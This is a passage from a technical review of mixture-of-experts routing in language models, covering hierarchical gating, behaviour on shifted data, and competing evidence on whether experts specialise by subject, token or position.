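Writing an expert's weight as its group's probability times its share within the group doesn't change anything by itself, because any flat softmax can be written that way. In the four-expert example from the first section, the softmax weights were 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. If the first two experts form a group, the group's probability is 0.87 and expert 1's share within it is 0.73, and their product is 0.64. Zhang (2026), in *E = T·H/(O+B)*, sorted 16 experts into four tiers but kept a single router over all of them. Accuracy on small photographs was 47.5%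 with the tiers and 47.3% without, as one would expect if the tiers are only labels.

Some hierarchical gates choose one group of experts and ignore the others. *SMILE* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) sends each token to one machine, then to one GPU on that machine, and multiplies the expert's output by both probabilities. Choosing in two steps can miss the expert that a flat router would rank first. If the weights are 0.35 and 0.05 in one group and 0.30 and 0.30 in the other, the top expert is in the first group, but the group gate prefers the second because its weights add up to 0.60, against 0.40 for the first.

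With 16 machines of 8 GPUs and one expert per GPU, a flat router needs 128 rows, while SMILE's two routers need 16 and 8. SMILE needs fewer rows because every machine uses the same second router, so the second factor, which ranks the eight positions for a token, no longer depends on the group. On 128 GPUs, a model with 3.7 billion parameters processed 20,011 training samples per second, against 8,112 with flat routing, and it learned equally fast per step. He et al. designed SMILE for speed and compared it with flat routing when training on ordinary web text.

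The other method, grouped routing, runs a fixed number of experts from every group, so each GPU does the same amount of work on every token. This allows fewer combinations of experts. Choosing 2 from each of four groups of 16 gives $120^4$, or about 207 million, possible sets, compared with 4.4 billion for a free choice of 8 from 64.

### Hi-MoE

The most detailed recent study of grouped routing is by Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*. They were concerned that experts in different groups, each trained on a similar mix of tokens, would learn the same things. Their method, Hi-MoE, keeps the usual balancing loss and adds two regularisers, which are extra terms in the training loss:

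$$R_{\text{inter}} = \lambda_{\text{inter}} \sum_{e \in S} p_e^2, \qquad R_{\text{intra}} = -\lambda_{\text{intra}} \sum_{e} p_e^2$$

Here $p_e$ is expert $e$'s weight in the softmax over all experts, and $S$ is the set of experts that run. The inter-group term penalises concentrating a token's weight on one or two of the chosen experts. Molodtsov and colleagues prove that a low value of this term limits how uneven the load across groups can be. The intra-group term rewards a peaked distribution, so that each token relies on a few experts and different experts learn from different text. Molodtsov and colleagues also subtract a small multiple of each expert's average past logit from its score, so that the router doesn't keep favouring the same experts.

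The two terms overlap more than their names suggest. Adding them gives

$$-(\lambda_{\text{intra}} - \lambda_{\text{inter}}) \sum_{e \in S} p_e^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{intra}} \sum_{e \notin S} p_e^2$$

Molodtsov and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{intra}}$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_{\text{inter}}$ to 0.05, so the sum of the two terms still rewards concentration on the chosen experts, but at half strength. When experts 1 and 3 run in the four-expert example, one from each pair, the inter-group term is 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021 and the intra-group term is −0.1 × 0.47 = −0.047.

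They tested each part on a model with about a billion parameters and eight experts per layer, grouped into four pairs, and ran one expert from each pair. They measured balance by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by the mean load. Lower values mean better balance.

| Added to plain grouped routing | Perplexity | Load variation |
|---|---|---|
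| Nothing | 2.977 | 0.25 |
| Intra-group term | 2.960 | 0.27 |
| Inter-group term | 2.972 | 0.21 |
| Average-logit correction | 2.976 | 0.25 |
| Both terms | 2.950 | 0.23 |
| Both terms and the correction | 2.947 | 0.23 |

The pattern matches the design, since one term mostly improves prediction and the other mostly improves balance. But the differences in prediction are small. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.025 for plain grouped routing and 0.019 for the full method, about as large as the gap between the two methods. The perplexity figures are probably average losses, because a perplexity near 3 would be implausibly low for web text in a model of this size.

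Molodtsov and colleagues also report that with flat routing, each token's four chosen experts came from 3.14 of the four pairs on average, and they conclude that tokens concentrate on a subset of the groups. However, choosing 4 of 8 experts at random would give the same average. The figure supports their point that flat routing leaves some GPUs idle for a given token, but it isn't evidence that tokens prefer particular groups.

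In the large test, they trained OLMoE's architecture and a Hi-MoE version of it on 58.54 billion tokens, passing through the data twice. The Hi-MoE version used 8 active experts, 2 from each of four groups. Load variation fell 40%, from 0.257 to 0.153, and average perplexity over 11 validation sets fell 5.6%. That average gives the most weight to the sets with the highest perplexity. The mean of the 11 percentage changes is a 4.7% reduction.

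The benchmark results are hard to interpret because these models were at an early stage of training, with perplexities around 40 on web text. For example, the score on the science part of MMLU rose from 21.2% to 25.9%, but the test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Each design also had only one run at this size. The perplexity gains are more convincing because they appeared on 10 of the 11 sets.

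Molodtsov and colleagues label none of these sets as out-of-distribution. Six come from Dolma, the source of the training data. Four others (general web text, Wikipedia, research papers and a broad public mixture) probably resemble the training data closely. The last is labeled "ice", probably for the International Corpus of English, a collection of English from many countries. It is the best candidate for unfamiliar text and the only set on which Hi-MoE did worse, but the 0.3% difference, from a single run, is too small to count as evidence in either direction.

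### One choice for a sentence, a task or a whole text

A gate can also be coarse in the sense that it routes a larger piece of text at once. Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Distillation*, compared several options in a translation model with 32 experts, trained on 30 language pairs. The model's encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation, and each can have its own kind of gate. The paper measures translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

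| Encoder routes by | Decoder routes by | Average BLEU | Peak speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | 22.6 | 130,000 |
| Sentence average | Sentence average | 19.9 | 130,000 |
| Language pair | Language pair | 21.4 | 230,000 |
| Target language | Target language | 22.9 | 230,000 |
| Token | Target language | 23.6 | 230,000 |
| Dense model | | 20.0 | 230,000 |

The best design selected experts for each token in the encoder and for each target language in the decoder. It is faster because a server translating into German loads only the experts for German. A fixed assignment of experts to languages, without a learned gate, scored 17.6. Kudugunta and colleagues also scaled the method to 200 language pairs, where it performed about as well as token-level routing and ran up to 2.6 times as fast.

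Their gate uses a label supplied with the request. A gate could use a subject label, such as "law" or "medicine", in the same way, but most text has no reliable label, and the gate will not have been trained on a label for a new subject. Quality was much lower when the gate made the coarse choice from the average of the sentence's tokens instead.

The coarsest design routes between whole stacks of transformer layers instead of between experts within a layer. In *TreeCoders* (Colonna D'Istria and Altahhan, 2024), each node of a tree is one such stack. After each node, a small network averages the hidden states of the whole sequence and picks one child, so the sequence follows a single path. The models had up to about 1.4 billion parameters, and most were trained on small text collections. In 57 comparisons with an ordinary transformer that had as many layers as one path through the tree, the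 tree had lower perplexity 64.9% of the time.

The advantage was small, usually around 1% or less, and part of it could be an artefact, because the average covers the whole sequence and the route therefore gives earlier tokens some information about later ones. Each two-way choice can carry one bit, so three choices could lower perplexity by up to 1.6% over a 128-token sequence. The route still clearly matters. On one collection, choosing branches at random raised perplexity from about 31 to 35 in a tree with one choice, to 40 with two and to 47 with three.

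### When the upper gate is wrong

A constructed example shows how an error by the group gate spreads. A layer has two groups of two experts, and the right expert for an unfamiliar token is expert 3, the first in the second group. The group gate gives 0.9 to the first group and 0.1 to the second. The first group's own gate gives its experts 0.6 and 0.4, and the second group's gate gives 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the group weights by the within-group weights gives the four experts 0.54, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01.

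| Selection rule | Experts that run | Weight on expert 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft gating | All four | 0.09 |
| Top group only | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Flat top-2 on the same weights | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| One expert from each group, renormalised | 1 and 3 | 0.14 |

The second gate correctly gave expert 3 a weight of 0.9, but the group gate limits every expert in that group to a combined weight of at most 0.1. If only the top group runs, expert 3 contributes nothing. Flat top-2 routing on the same weights also leaves out expert 3, so a hierarchy isn't always worse here. Taking one expert from each group includes expert 3 in this case, but it would fail in others, such as when the two best experts are both in the first group.

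At the output, soft gating is only slightly better than ignoring the second group, because 91% of the weight is still on the wrong experts. It helps more in training. Suppose expert 3 makes the right answer 50 times as probable as each of the other experts does. Its responsibility in the EM formula is then (0.09 × 50) / (0.09 × 50 + 0.91) = 0.83, so training pushes the group gate's weight for the second group from 0.1 toward a target of about 0.83. If the gate instead makes a hard choice of the first group, expert 3's output is never computed and the gate isn't corrected. The correction also depends on knowing the right answer, which neither method has once the model is in use.

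Each added level is another point where a token can be misrouted. If each gate were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a token would reach the right leaf 81% of the time with two levels and 73% with three.

A hierarchy may help with unfamiliar inputs because broad choices may be easier to make than fine ones. A gate that chooses between 4 groups gets 16 times as many training tokens per option as one that chooses between 64 experts, if both spread tokens evenly. A badly misspelt French contract is still recognisably French, even if a finer gate would misroute its individual words. A wrong second choice would also do less damage, because the other experts in the group would have been trained on some French too.

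This argument only works if the groups have a clear meaning. Groups chosen only to match GPUs need not have one, and then a wrong choice within the right group may be as bad as any other. The translation results offer some support for meaningful groups. Kudugunta and colleagues found that their gains also held for two language pairs with no training examples. A gate that uses only the target language already has a suitable choice for such a pair, because it has seen that language as a target during training.

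### Tests on shifted data

Very few studies have compared hierarchical and flat gates on data unlike the training data. The clearest examples use small image classifiers and delivery-route planners, and there seems to be no comparable test in a large language model.

In *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts*, Nguyen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a mixture of clean and corrupted ones. In the setting they describe, half the test images had strongly altered brightness, which is a fairly mild shift because the objects stay the same. They compared a flat model with 8 experts to a hierarchical one with two groups of 4. The hierarchical model outperformed the flat one by more on the mixture than on clean images. They attribute this to the hierarchy's finer division of the input space, but didn't test that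 explanation separately.

In the same study, Laplace gates at both levels worked best on both clean and corrupted images. The usual gate scores a branch by the product $a_i \cdot x$, while a Laplace gate uses the negative distance $-\lVert a_i - x \rVert$. Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by how quickly the experts' parameters can be estimated from data, but Laplace gates may also help under shift because they limit the gate's confidence. With the usual gate, doubling the length of the input doubles the gap between two scores, so the gate can become extremely confident about inputs far from the training data. With a Laplace gate, the gap can't exceed the distance between the two centres. If the centres are 2 apart, the larger of two weights is at most about 0.88 for any input. This limit follows from the formula, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether it explains the results.

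Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MVMoE*, trained a transformer to plan delivery routes under different constraints, such as time windows or a limit on route length. In the hierarchical version, an upper gate in the decoder uses the average of a whole batch to send that batch either to a layer with four experts or to an ordinary dense layer. They trained on 6 kinds of problem and tested on 10 others that combine the same constraints in new ways. On the new problems, with 100 customers each, the hierarchical version did slightly worse than the flat version, which has no upper gate. Its routes were on average 6.0% longer than those of the best conventional solver, compared with 5.8% for the flat version and 6.2% for a dense model.

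The result reversed on a standard collection of benchmark problems, many of them much larger than the 100-customer problems used in training. The flat version did poorly on problems with more than 500 customers, and the hierarchical version was better on most of the collection. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that hierarchical gating generalises better. However, their upper gate can route inputs to a dense layer instead of the experts, so the advantage may come from that option, which a hierarchy with experts on every branch would lack.

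A later route planner chooses experts once per problem, based on a learned summary of how the problem's customers are distributed. *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports better results than earlier planners on both familiar and shifted problems. But the planner also has redesigned experts and trains on a changing mixture of customer distributions, and that training alone could make it more robust to shift.

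## Do trained routers specialise, or do the same few experts handle everything?

Balancing and hierarchy affect how a router distributes tokens, but they don't determine whether experts specialise. A trained router might send legal text to some experts and chemistry to others, or it might use the same few experts for nearly everything. Studies of trained models have found evidence of both patterns, sometimes in the same model. If experts specialise by subject, the router has to send an unfamiliar input to the right ones, whereas if a few experts process most tokens, a poor choice among the others has little effect.

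### Evidence that routes follow content

Developers usually look for specialisation by running text from several fields through a model and counting which experts run. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite the reports on DeepSeek-V3, dots.llm1 and OLMoE as examples of this approach. Routing also varies with language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares each expert's average routing weight on Hebrew and on English, and counts a relative difference above 0.1 as a preference. By this fairly low threshold, 56.2% of experts in a Qwen base model preferred one of the two languages, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

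Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, tested the instruction-tuned version of OLMoE on 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, generating 32 tokens after each. A prompt's routing signature is the share of assignments that each of the 64 experts received in each of the 16 layers, a total of 1,024 numbers. Signatures had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories. Random routing with the same totals per layer gave a similarity between these two values. A simple classifier given only the signatures identified the correct category 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

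Code and stories use different words, though, so a router that responded only to the current token would also produce different signatures for them. Avinash did not compare the classifier with one that counts words.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, removed this confound by holding the word fixed. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry". In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences. In others it does not, as with carrying camping gear and sound that carries over water. Their prompt asks for a definition of the word in its sentence and ends by repeating the word. They then counted how many experts the two versions had in common, corrected for chance:

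$$\text{score} = \frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of shared experts. If two tokens share half their experts, the score is 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 experts per token, but 0.33 in Mixtral 8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 and so has more overlap by chance.

In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word kept its sense. A second test fixed the sentence and changed the word. In a remark about a show, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserved more of the route than replacing it with "notable". The differences were statistically clear, were largest in the middle layers, and mostly grew with model size. But they were only a few hundredths on this scale, so meaning changes a given word's route only slightly.

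### Evidence that routes follow the token

Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of experts for different subjects in Mixtral. A set of computer-generated maths problems was a mild exception, which they attributed to its narrow, artificial text. They also found that neighbouring tokens tend to share experts. A token's top expert would match the previous token's 12.5% of the time by chance, but the actual rate was about 14% in the first layer, 24% to 28% in the middle one and 20% to 26% in the last, whatever the subject.

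Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenMoE* that the experts in their models, which have 32 per layer, specialised little by type of text (web, books or code) or by programming language. The experts specialised more clearly by human language. For example, the router sent both simplified and traditional Chinese disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and both Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

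The strongest specialisation was by token. The fragments "ed" and "an" each went mostly to a few fixed experts, regardless of the words around them, a pattern Xue and colleagues called "context-independent specialization". Similar tokens also shared experts: "can", "will" and "would" tended to go to expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" to expert 30. Code and mathematics often went to expert 21, apparently because it handled tokens common in both, such as the equals sign and the line break. These routing patterns formed very early and persisted when Xue and colleagues cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective.

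OpenMoE caps the number of tokens each expert may take, so a text with unusual token frequencies can overload a few experts even if the load is even over the training data. The model dropped few tokens on web text and code. On multilingual text and chat instructions, it dropped a large share of the later tokens in each sequence because earlier ones had already filled the experts. Fine-tuning on instructions did not noticeably help.

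Expert choice also correlates with part of speech. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, recorded which experts processed each token in six models across 5,000 English sentences. They then trained a small network to predict the token's part of speech from that list alone. It was right 75% of the time for OLMoE and 80% to 89% for the others. But a lookup that gives each word its most common part of speech scored 91%, so the routes may carry no grammatical information beyond what the word itself provides.

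Token identity alone does not explain routing in newer models. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues listed the 100 tokens most often routed to it and used the list to predict whether the expert would run in a new passage. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted runs that were correct with the share of actual runs that were predicted. The lists scored 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 in OLMoE, barely above the 0.26 from always predicting that the expert would run. Descriptions based on recurring features in the hidden states, which include context, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively.

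Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick dispute OpenMoE's finding that routing is bound to the token. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated many of the same experts in an everyday context and a programming context in the first layer, but far fewer in later layers. They suspect that OpenMoE was not trained for long enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xue and colleagues found the same token-bound routing in the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, against 1.1 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE. They did not find it in Mixtral. They think Mixtral's developers started from a dense model and copied its weights into every expert, so the experts began alike and the hidden states already carried meaning.

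### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that the same experts handle everything. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, including physics, the humanities, and business and law, and ran the questions through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of its 64 routed experts on each token, plus 2 shared ones. For each question, the researchers recorded the full softmax over all routed experts in each layer, by default at the last token of the prompt. They averaged these weights over each domain and took the $k$ experts with the highest averages as that domain's set.

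Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two domains' sets of experts. It is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, and identical sets score 1. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically shared more than seven of their eight experts. Random sets of 8 from 64 would share one on average.

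Wang, Xu and colleagues define a "standing committee" as the experts that make the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and that no other such expert beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. In the layers they highlight, the committees had 2 to 5 members and received up to 70% of the routing weight. They conclude that these experts handle reasoning and grammar while the others supply subject knowledge. Their evidence is that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly go to committee members in several domains, while technical terms scatter across experts.

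The share of weight is less striking because a layer that runs six experts and weights them equally gives any four of them 67%.

| Model and layer | Committee members | Experts that run | Committee's share of weight | Share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 | 6 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 6 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 8 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
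| OLMoE, 16 | 3 | 8 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 8 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 3 | 8 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Across all nine highlighted layers, the committee's share ranged from 0.4 percentage points below this baseline to 13.4 points above it. The same arithmetic explains most of the inequality between experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 when one expert takes everything. The coefficient was 0.90 for OLMoE and 0.95 for Qwen3, and they infer that a larger pool of experts makes a few of them more dominant. But if the same 8 experts took all the weight in equal shares, the coefficient would be 0.875 with 64 experts and 0.938 with 128.

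The choice of token matters when interpreting the finding that the same experts rank highest in every domain. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject, and at that position the model is always about to produce a letter. A router that responded only to the current token, or only to the coming output, would therefore get an overlap score of 1 across domains. High overlap at the last token is weak evidence about how the model routes the physics or the law in the question.

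The published figures also fit the definition poorly. The paper lists four experts with averages between 0.78 and 0.88 in layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but average softmax weights in one layer can't sum to more than one. These numbers look more like how often the router selects each expert. One step of the method also keeps only domains whose routing vectors form a separate cluster, so it presupposes some specialisation.

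Wang, Xu and colleagues checked that the effect wasn't specific to MMLU by repeating the analysis on web text in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, of 1 to 4 experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight, but the members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers they report for both kinds of text, six have committees with no member in common, and the other eight have committees that share exactly one. The committees therefore persist across subjects within MMLU, but mostly not across kinds of text.

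Committee membership also depends on how many experts are active. In OLMoE, only 39% of the committee members remained when the number of active experts changed from 8 to 6. With 4 active, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

### What happened when they removed the committee

As a stronger test, Wang, Xu and colleagues removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time by setting its routing weights to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights and reran MMLU.

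| Layer masked | Committee members | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Removing one to four experts from any one of the other eight layers tested left between 4% and 19% of answers correct. That is a very large drop for so few experts, and it shows that they matter for this test.

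The masking experiment does not show that these experts matter because they belong to a committee. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with masking random experts, or other experts that run equally often. Removing each token's highest-weighted experts should hurt performance even if every token had a different set. A useful control would mask experts that carry the same weight on a question but are not in the top group across domains.

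The errors are also odd for a loss of reasoning. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions and got about 5% of those right. A model that had lost knowledge would fall to the 25% expected from guessing. The much lower score suggests that masking garbled the output or pushed it towards particular wrong letters.

In layer 10, the committee is a single expert, number 60. Committees of one occur in 21 of the 90 layers across the three models. Wang, Xu and colleagues distinguish their committees from the "super experts" that Su and colleagues described in 2025, which are single experts with disproportionate activity, ranked individually. In the layers with one-expert committees, the two ideas are nearly the same, and the evidence is for one important expert rather than a group.

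Load balancing gives another reason to doubt that the same committee runs on every token. If the four committee members in layer 19 ran on every token, each would receive more than ten times its fair share, which balancing methods prevent in most layers. Routes can still be nearly identical at one position in a prompt while load is nearly even over ordinary text, because that position is a tiny part of the text.

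### Why similar tokens take similar routes

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation that covers both sets of findings. The router is a linear map, so the difference between two tokens' logits is $W(h_i - h_j)$, and two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same logits. Their Proposition 1 makes this precise:

$$\lVert W h_i - W h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j) \rVert$$

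$\Pi$ keeps the main directions in which the hidden states of real text differ and discards the rest. The proof splits $h_i - h_j$ into the part $\Pi$ keeps and the part it discards. $\lVert W\Pi \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch the kept part. The last term is negligible if the discarded directions carry little variation, which held for DeepSeek-V2-Lite when $\Pi$ kept 1,200 of its 2,048 directions. Close hidden states therefore give close logits, and how close depends on how strongly the router responds to the directions in which text varies.

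Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the router rows for two experts are (1, 0) and (0, 0). Tokens with hidden states (2, 0) and (2.1, 0.3) are close together and get logits of (2, 0) and (2.1, 0). A token with hidden state (2, 9) is far from both but also gets logits of (2, 0), because the logits depend only on the first number.

The proposition shows only that similar hidden states are sufficient to explain similar expert use, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call them both necessary and sufficient. Their measurements match the narrower claim. They compared pairs of tokens from 16 web documents in the middle layer of five models. Tokens with close hidden states always had close logits, but tokens with distant hidden states sometimes did too.

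Close logits also don't guarantee the same experts, because a small change can move an expert across the top-$k$ cutoff. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 main directions of the 2,048 in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. This instability in the lower ranks is a reason to expect studies that count all $k$ experts equally to give different answers from studies that weight them.

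On this account, text from different domains goes to different experts when its hidden states differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web documents with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same one, and across all pairs, documents with more similar hidden states used more similar experts. That is enough to produce the domain patterns in developers' reports. It does not establish that an expert is better at mathematics than its neighbours, only that mathematical tokens land in its region. (The same geometry predicts a less confident router on shuffled text, which they also observed.)

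Their Proposition 2 concerns what the balancing loss does to this geometry. Write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a direction that all tokens share and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. Use a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average softmax weights and an even split. When the logits are small, the softmax is nearly linear:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\,(z_i - \bar z)$$

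where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. Averaging over tokens cancels the $\xi_i$ and leaves only $W\mu$, so the loss becomes

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( (W\mu)_i - \overline{W\mu} \Big)^2$$

The load-balancing loss is near zero only if $\mu$, the part of the input that all tokens share, adds almost the same amount to every expert's logit. With four experts, if $\mu$ adds 0.4 to the first logit and nothing to the others, the first expert's average weight is about 0.33 instead of 0.25, and training on the loss shrinks that 0.4 difference. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the routing, so the router ends up ignoring $\mu$.

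Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this is why balancing over small batches removed specialisation in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. If a GPU holds only mathematical text, $\mu$ includes whatever marks the text as mathematical, and the loss trains the router to ignore it. Lasy and colleagues think small-batch balancing also helps explain why each expert collects unrelated features.

In gpt-oss-20b, which trained with a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not, and its weights respond less to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which trained without the loss, don't show this weaker response. But they also used the Muon optimiser instead of AdamW, and Trinity Mini's hidden states don't grow more alike with depth. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of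 the loss from that of the optimiser.

### The same problem, different experts

If routes follow hidden states, they may not match a person's judgement of which texts have the same content. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, with solutions written by 60 models, and examined which experts those solutions activate in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the assignments, then compared the sets by Jaccard similarity.

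Routes overlapped by about 60% for solutions by two different models to the same question, and by about as much for solutions by one model to two different questions. The overlap was clearly higher only for repeated attempts by the same model at the same question. A model's habits of phrasing and layout apparently influence the route as much as the problem does. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether mathematics and law go to different experts.

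They also tracked how routing changes as a model writes. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a request for a plain explanation and one for a mathematical explanation of the same concept. While processing the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both members of each pair. Once it began its answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts did not indicate which would happen.

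In the most extreme case, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts in its later layers to process a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon and a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. As the model generated its answer to the question, its expert use moved away from the Wimbledon pattern, and it did so sooner in the deeper layers.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, choosing those that a single handwritten paragraph used most. When they did this in the last two layers, the loss on prompts from four different subjects rose by less than 10%, but the loss on text that included generated answers rose substantially. Someone who tested only the prompts would have concluded that the other 20 experts were nearly useless.

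The proposed explanation is that later layers represent what the model is about to write rather than what it has just processed. gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same few formatting tokens, so its last layers converge on the same state for any prompt. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and ERNIE 4.5, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, did not show a comparable effect. But in other models, repeating an input several times sent unrelated texts to similar experts as the shared direction in the hidden states grew stronger.

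Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing mostly at the last prompt token, where the coming output is most alike across questions. The standing committee of experts they report may therefore reflect a real convergence that is specific to the point just before the model answers.

### How both pictures can be right

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counts and where in the text it looks.

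| Study | What it counts | Which tokens | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Experts that run | Whole documents | Little difference between subjects |
| Xue and colleagues | Experts that run | Whole texts, third mixture-of-experts layer | Routes follow the token |
| Olson and colleagues | Experts that run | One repeated word | Meaning shifts the route slightly |
| Avinash | Experts that run | Prompt and 32 generated tokens | Routes differ by task |
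| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Softmax weights | Mostly the last prompt token | Same experts in every domain |

Counting how often experts run and adding up their gating weights can give opposite impressions of the same layer. Suppose a layer runs 8 of 64 experts per token, and one expert runs on every token with a weight of 0.5. The other seven come from separate pools for law and chemistry. The two subjects then share only one eighth of their expert assignments, which makes the layer look specialised, but half of the gating weight, which makes it look centralised.

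Routing also varies with depth. In early layers, the hidden state is still close to the token's embedding, so routing depends mainly on the token's identity. Antoine and colleagues found that early layers held more part-of-speech information in three of their six models. The effect of word sense peaked in the middle layers, and Avinash's task signal peaked around layer 13 of 16. The convergence in gpt-oss-20b appeared near the end of the network.

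Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specialising in subjects or processing particular tokens. They had a language model describe each expert from passages on which the expert's output was large, and most descriptions then predicted the expert's activity well. Lasy and colleagues tested the same method on harder samples, where the expert was active 15% of the time instead of half. It scored 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE, worse than their own descriptions, which allow each expert several unrelated jobs. One expert responded both to C preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices. A description based only on the passages with the largest outputs probably captures one real job and misses the others.

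Lasy and colleagues apply the same point to reports that some experts specialise in code, particular languages or safety refusals. If removing an expert makes a model lose an ability, that expert contributes to the ability but may also do other things.

If each expert serves several domains, individual neurons within it may still specialise. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron (an entry of an expert's hidden vector) by how much it adds to the layer's output on a given kind of text, including the expert's routing weight. In six models, they took the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, including code, medicine and mathematics. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

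Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked for experts that held more than their share of the neurons particular to one domain. These experts made up 13% to 23% of the total and held 66% to 83% of the domain's neurons. They also received more traffic from their own domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. This agreement is partly due to the method, because the score used to identify the neurons includes the routing weight. When they corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlation between an expert's neurons and its traffic fell but stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.38. An expert can therefore serve many domains and still do somewhat different work for each.

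Experts can overlap without being interchangeable. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states each expert receives. These directions differed about as much between experts as between regions within one expert, so the experts don't handle separate parts of the hidden-state space. Yet the chosen experts always described a token better than a substitute set with a similar load, which left a median of 1.28 times as much of the hidden state unexplained. Proposition 1 partly predicts this, because each expert's directions come from the tokens it already receives. In a more independent test, based on next-token prediction, Tian and colleagues kept the route fixed and added lower-ranked experts one position at a time. The loss clearly fell in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Lower-ranked experts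 can therefore improve prediction, even if the top few contribute most.

A model may not need experts that match human categories. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), small models trained on several tasks at once spread the tasks diffusely over their experts, with or without a balancing loss. Adding a loss that rewards sending each task to its own expert divided the tasks cleanly, but accuracy was about the same.

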